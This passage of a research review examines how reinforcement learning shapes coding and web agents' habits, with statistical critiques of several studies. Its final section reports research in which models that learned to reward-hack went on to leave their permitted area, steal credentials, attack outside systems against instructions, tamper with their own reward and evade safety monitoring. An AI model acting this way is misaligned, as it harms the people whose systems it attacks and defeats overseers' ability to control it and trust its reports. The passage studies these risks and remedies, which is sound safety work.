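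If the split is right, the trained model failed 35 tasks that the starting model had solved. Those rollouts would presumably show the trained model dropping requirements and skipping checks, as failed rollouts do. In the other 77 pairs, the starting model must have made a fatal mistake that the trained model avoided, which would be true even if training had done nothing. If the same model ran twice with a 50% chance of solving each task, the second run would, on average, solve a quarter of the tasks after the first run had failed them. A reader would find the second run more careful in each of those pairs.

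Chance should turn about as many failures into successes as successes into failures, so it could account for up to about 35 of the 77 new successes. If gains and losses were equally likely, an imbalance this large would arise only about once in 10,000 times, so training probably helped. However, a reader can't tell which of the 77 pairs show its effect.

A control that takes little effort is to run the starting model twice and have the same readers describe the tasks that only the second run solved. If they report better planning and checking in the second run as often as they do for the trained model, their descriptions are not evidence about the effect of training.

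### Habits that failed in new environments

Xi and colleagues examined failed rollouts across all their combinations of training and test environments. GPT-5-mini sorted each one into one of eight categories, including misread instructions, invalid actions, guessing instead of using a tool, and ending the task too early.

Confirmation bias, where the agent treated an answer as correct or a step as finished without further checking, accounted for more than 10% of failures in every setting. Xi and colleagues suggest that trained agents become overconfident. That may be true, but untrained language models also accept wrong answers without checking, so supporting the claim requires a comparison with the starting model's figure.

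On WebShop, inconsistent memory accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. In these failures, agents forgot results they had already seen, contradicted themselves or repeated finished steps. Xi and colleagues think the large amount of text on WebShop's pages overwhelms agents that haven't learned to pick out what matters.

The difference is larger across all attempts than among failures alone, because agents trained elsewhere also fail more often. If every point missing from the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop scores is treated as a failure, inconsistent memory would affect roughly 0.6% of all attempts by the WebShop agent and 15% of those by the others. This is a rough estimate because WebShop gives partial credit. The comparison is between agents with and without WebShop training, so it doesn't show that training on ALFWorld or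 BabyAI made memory worse, and the starting model may have had the same problem.

Guessing was common on SearchQA whether or not the agent had trained there, at 23.8% and 21.2% of failures. It is a weakness of these agents, then, but it isn't evidence of poor transfer. (The habit of inventing an answer when a tool breaks is partly a product of the reward.)

In one published rollout, an agent trained on ALFWorld tried to answer a SearchQA question by repeatedly sending nearly the same query. It got the same results and failed. The agent trained on SearchQA also failed at first, but it made its queries more specific and found the answer. The repetition looks like a habit carried over from ALFWorld, but a single example can't establish that. The ALFWorld agent's SearchQA score was only 1.6 points below the starting model's, so if it repeated searches much more often than before training, this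 did little harm on average. Counting near-identical searches by the ALFWorld agent and the starting model would show whether the repetition increased.

The study's best example of useful transfer compares the trained agent with the starting model. On a WebShop task, the starting model pasted the whole instruction into the search box and chose a product from the wrong category. The agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right item. The same training raised the average WebShop score by 18.5 points, so the example is at least consistent with the overall change.

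### Habits that carried over from office work to code

Surge AI's office study also counted behaviours in all 731 pairs of SWE-Bench Pro rollouts, which avoids the bias of reading only new successes.

| Behaviour on SWE-Bench Pro | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that only look something up, per run | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Share of retrieved text already seen in the run | 22.5% | 14.3% |
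| Files changed that the reference solution also changed | 2.69 | 3.08 |
| Lines added | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Runs with a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Position of the first test, as a share of the run | 70.8% | 62.0% |
| Runs in which a passing test was followed by another edit | 5.9% | 12.9% |

A formal test here means a command that calls a standard test program, such as pytest. The share of runs that included a formal test almost doubled, although no training task involved software engineering and testing was not part of the reward. The model also reread less and made much smaller changes. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that habits learned on office tasks can carry over to coding.

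About 262 more runs included a test, but the agent solved only 42 more tasks, so most of the extra testing didn't turn a failure into a success.

Ritchie and colleagues interpret the last row as a sign that agents increasingly used tests to guide work in progress. However, most of the increase in that row comes from more runs having tests. Among runs with a test, the share with a later edit rose only from about 16% to 18%.

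The number of added lines can also be misleading. A few rollouts that generated enormous files could account for much of the starting model's average, so the median would be more informative. As Mehta and colleagues note, a smaller change isn't necessarily better, and the reference solution isn't the only correct one.

The cause is uncertain as well. The model may have learned to check from the demonstrations it imitated first, or the reward's minimum for effort may have encouraged checking. Counting the same behaviours in the checkpoint saved between the two training stages would distinguish these explanations.

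From the 103 newly solved cases, the researchers described four differences between the starting model and the trained one: choosing the right immediate goal, gathering and keeping relevant facts, holding on to the original requirements, and checking the result. A course-planning task shows the difference in holding on to requirements. Every course had to be at second-year level, and the starting model correctly ruled out STAT1010. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it chose STAT1010 anyway and wrote that all the courses met the rule. The trained model moved a different course instead.

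In a similar lapse on a coding task, the starting model wrote a parser that correctly preserved line endings, then changed it to satisfy an old test that expected the previous behaviour. The trained model recognised that the test was out of date. These examples make the four categories easy to understand, but the researchers developed the categories while reading the cases, so another team would need to test them on fresh rollouts, including newly failed ones.

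### Failures at the last step

In Surge AI's coding study, Mehta and colleagues again concentrated on tasks that the starting model failed and the trained model solved, this time from DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and SWE-Marathon. The starting model often did most of the work and then failed in one of four ways:

- It lost a requirement. On a task with 20 requirements, it wrote two functions in the wrong place and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137.
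- It tested only what it had built. Its code handled one of two required ways to define a function, and so did every test it wrote.
- It broke something that had to stay. Asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they load, it deleted two components that the task said to preserve.
- It checked its work against its own assumption. It treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, then tested the solution on data that it had made under the same assumption.

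On the same tasks, the trained model avoided these failures. On the physics problem, it chose a two-dimensional solution in advance, worked out the input that should produce it, and used the pair as an independent test. On another task, it had to write a file decompressor with no reference program available, so it first wrote a compressor to produce test files.

In 59% of the starting model's 83 failed DeepSWE runs, the model passed at least 80% of the tests for the new feature, so near-misses were frequent. Breaking something that already worked, one of the four failures above, happened in only 16% of the failed runs, or about 13. The same counts for the trained model's failed runs would show whether it had become more careful or had just solved the particular tasks that the researchers read.

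The trained model also took fewer steps while scoring higher. Its median run on DeepSWE had 98 steps, down from 150, and its median run on Terminal-Bench 3 had 78, down from 102. In Xi and colleagues' study, the 3-billion-parameter agent trained on easy BabyAI tasks cut its average number of turns from 10.8 to 4.2 and also scored higher. On TermiGen, however, shorter output came from an agent that passed a few tests and stopped, so length means little without scores from outside the training environment.

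### Which behaviours predict success

Yao and colleagues used rollouts from their 8-billion-parameter model on four command-line benchmarks to test statistically whether behaviour was linked to success. They described each rollout in two ways. One description covered the type of task and which of 60 skills appeared, such as running a test suite or installing a package. The other covered 12 behaviours that a program could detect, such as repeating commands or inspecting files before changing them.

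They then trained a simple classifier on each description to predict whether the agent had solved the task. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random solved task above a random unsolved one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The behaviours gave an AUC of 0.64 before reinforcement learning and 0.74 after it, while the AUC for the skills stayed between 0.48 and 0.56. If the test used one rollout for each of the 589 tasks, the starting checkpoint solved only about 80 of them, and the rise in the behaviours' AUC is a little over twice its standard error. This is reasonably good evidence of a change, but far from conclusive.

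These are some of the individual results after reinforcement learning:

| Behaviour | AUC | Link with success |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects something in the last three commands before finishing | 0.632 | Positive |
| Repeats earlier commands | 0.631 | Negative |
| Uses a wide range of commands | 0.615 | Positive |
| Spends more commands on inspection | 0.596 | Positive |
| Gets many errors | 0.563 | Negative |
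| Changes approach after an error | 0.531 | Positive |
| Finishes after an error or without checking | 0.507 | Almost none |
| All 12 behaviours together | 0.735 | |

We can't conclude that skills hardly matter, because the skill description records, for example, whether an agent ran a test suite, but not whether it ran the right tests or understood the output. Yao and colleagues define a skill as the ability to carry out a single step correctly, which the description doesn't capture. By that definition, the number of errors is at least partly a measure of skill, yet it is classed as a behaviour.

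### Rewarding one habit and penalising another

The two strongest predictors were checking before finishing and repeating commands. Yao and colleagues turned each into a training signal, adding a small amount to the GRPO advantage of the turns concerned:

$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = A_{i,t} + s_{i,t}$$

Here $A_{i,t}$ is the ordinary advantage of token $t$ in rollout $i$. In one run, $s_{i,t}$ was positive for turns that checked the work before finishing, and in the other it was −0.05 for turns that repeated earlier turns.

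A turn counted as a repeat if both the command and the tool's reply had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 with those of an earlier turn. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Two ten-word commands that differ in one word share 9 of 11 distinct words, which gives 0.82. Including the reply was sensible because rerunning a test after a repair usually gives different output, so the rerun isn't penalised.

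The agent penalised for repeating itself did so less often, and its average score on the four benchmarks improved noticeably. The agent rewarded for checking its work did so more often, but its score didn't improve. Yao and colleagues conclude that checking is correlated with success but doesn't directly cause it.

The difficulty of the tasks is one possible reason. Suppose that half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that checking never affects the outcome:

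| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a check | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Success with a check | 60% | 5% | 45% |
| Success without a check | 60% | 5% | 17% |

Across all tasks, rollouts with a check succeed far more often only because most of them are on easy tasks, so teaching the agent to check every time would not raise its success rate. A developer can remove this effect by comparing rollouts of the same task. GRPO already produces eight for every training task, so the comparison needs no extra data.

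The way Yao and colleagues measured checking adds to the problem. They counted a rollout as checked only if it ended with a "done" action, and a rollout that ran out of time or turns without that action was scored as a failure. Unfinished rollouts are therefore both unchecked and unsuccessful by definition, which probably accounts for some of the correlation. If every rollout had finished, the first and seventh behaviours in the table would be close to opposites and should predict success about equally well, but their AUCs are 0.632 and 0.507.

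The reward was also easy to earn, because any command that only reads something, even one that lists the files in a folder, counted as a check. The agent may have learned to look at something before finishing without learning to test whether its work was right. Rewarding such checks didn't help in this experiment, but a good test of the requirements, like those in the coding study, might still be useful.

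Penalising repetition worked better, perhaps because a repeated command with the same result wastes a turn on almost any task. The penalty also still applies when all eight rollouts fail and the ordinary advantage is therefore zero, so the agent learns something from tasks it can't yet solve. The gain may have come from this extra signal as well as from breaking loops.

Repetition can also have a mundane cause. In Surge AI's office study, the model sometimes repeated a malformed call, such as one that passed text where the tool required a number, until it ran out of context. A clearer error message might fix that without any training.

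### Does training only recombine existing skills?

Yao and colleagues cite these results as evidence that reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model combines skills it already has. Their other evidence is a comparison of which of the 60 skills appeared in each task before and after reinforcement learning.

Rare skills stayed rare, and skills that tended to appear together continued to do so, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two checkpoints. The correlation was only 0.27 for how similar tasks were in the skills they used. The agent seemed to have the same skills but use them on different tasks.

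The contrast between 0.83 and 0.27 is weaker evidence than it appears. Each skill's pattern is based on 589 tasks, while each task's pattern is based on only 60 skills, most of which don't appear in a given rollout. Random differences between attempts, and mistakes by the model that labelled the skills, will therefore lower the correlation for tasks much more. Running the starting checkpoint twice would show how low that correlation is without any training. If those two runs also gave about 0.3, the result would not be evidence of an effect of reinforcement learning.

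A fixed list of 60 skills can't reveal a skill that isn't on it. It also can't show whether the agent got better at the skills it already had, which would raise scores without any recombination.

The more modest part of the claim, that a very rare skill will usually stay rare, is well supported, at least for a run of 400 steps like this one. The fall in pass@k in some puzzles also suggests that training can concentrate a model on solutions it already had. Mehta and colleagues reach a similar view from their coding study, where the starting model seemed to have most of the knowledge it needed. It is still unclear whether longer training can build new skills from such beginnings.

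For a developer, the practical consequence is to count rare but necessary skills before reinforcement learning, and to cover them in the demonstrations.

### When reward hacking spreads to other tasks

The habits described so far make an agent less useful. Reward hacking can also teach an agent habits that make it dangerous in situations its training never covered.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported taking a pretrained model through to reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's production environments, some of which it could cheat on. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, describes how Anthropic's models went on to misbehave in unrelated settings after discovering the cheats. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nobody trained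 the model on the other bad behaviour. Golechha and colleagues found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's production training and released their code.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They consider the model a plausible stand-in for what ordinary training might produce if a company made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

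The model learned to cheat in training, and then did worse things in other settings. In simulated security exercises, it left the area it was meant to work in, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get the answer key. In one exercise, the instructions prohibited attacking any outside target, but the model attacked one even after describing it as real. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Any claim that the training caused the attacks needs this comparison with the starting model.

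Some evidence, however, suggests that the habit stays confined to settings that resemble a test. In these incidents, the model's written reasoning focused heavily on satisfying the grader or getting a high score. The model appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. All the attacks also took place in simulations.

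That view is right about the motive but is less reassuring than it seems. The model learned a general willingness to do whatever earned the score, including kinds of harm absent from the original cheats. Much of an agent's real work has something like a grader, such as a test suite that must pass or a customer who must approve the result. A habit confined to such work can therefore still appear often in use, and ordinary tests will miss it. Qi and colleagues say that it was very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that the model was misaligned.

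Anthropic had the same problem outside the laboratory. In its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, the company said its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a broken security exercise with no permitted solution. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for recent incidents of this kind.

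*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), an independent replication in a simple open-source environment with four or five training runs per condition, found that reward hacking increased misalignment and that two remedies limited the increase. One made the environment robust, so that cheating no longer earned a reward. The other was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting. This is meant to keep the model from learning to cheat against its instructions. The study's error margins cover variation between test samples but don't properly cover variation between training runs, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

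A third remedy, fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents, also failed. The documents were meant to give the model a belief that would have the same protective effect as the prompt. In behavioural tests before reinforcement learning, the model seemed to have accepted the belief, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned, so its answers in those tests were a poor guide to how the training would affect it.

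Fixing the graders is the safer remedy because it also avoids wasting training on false rewards, but Qi and colleagues expect some cheating to remain in very large training runs. Inoculation prompting is a sensible backup. To check whether the cheating has spread, a developer can give the starting and trained models tasks that have no legitimate solution, once with a visible score at stake and once without. If the trained model cheats more than the starting model only when the score is visible, that would suggest the kind of reward seeking that Qi and colleagues found, which a test without a grader would miss.
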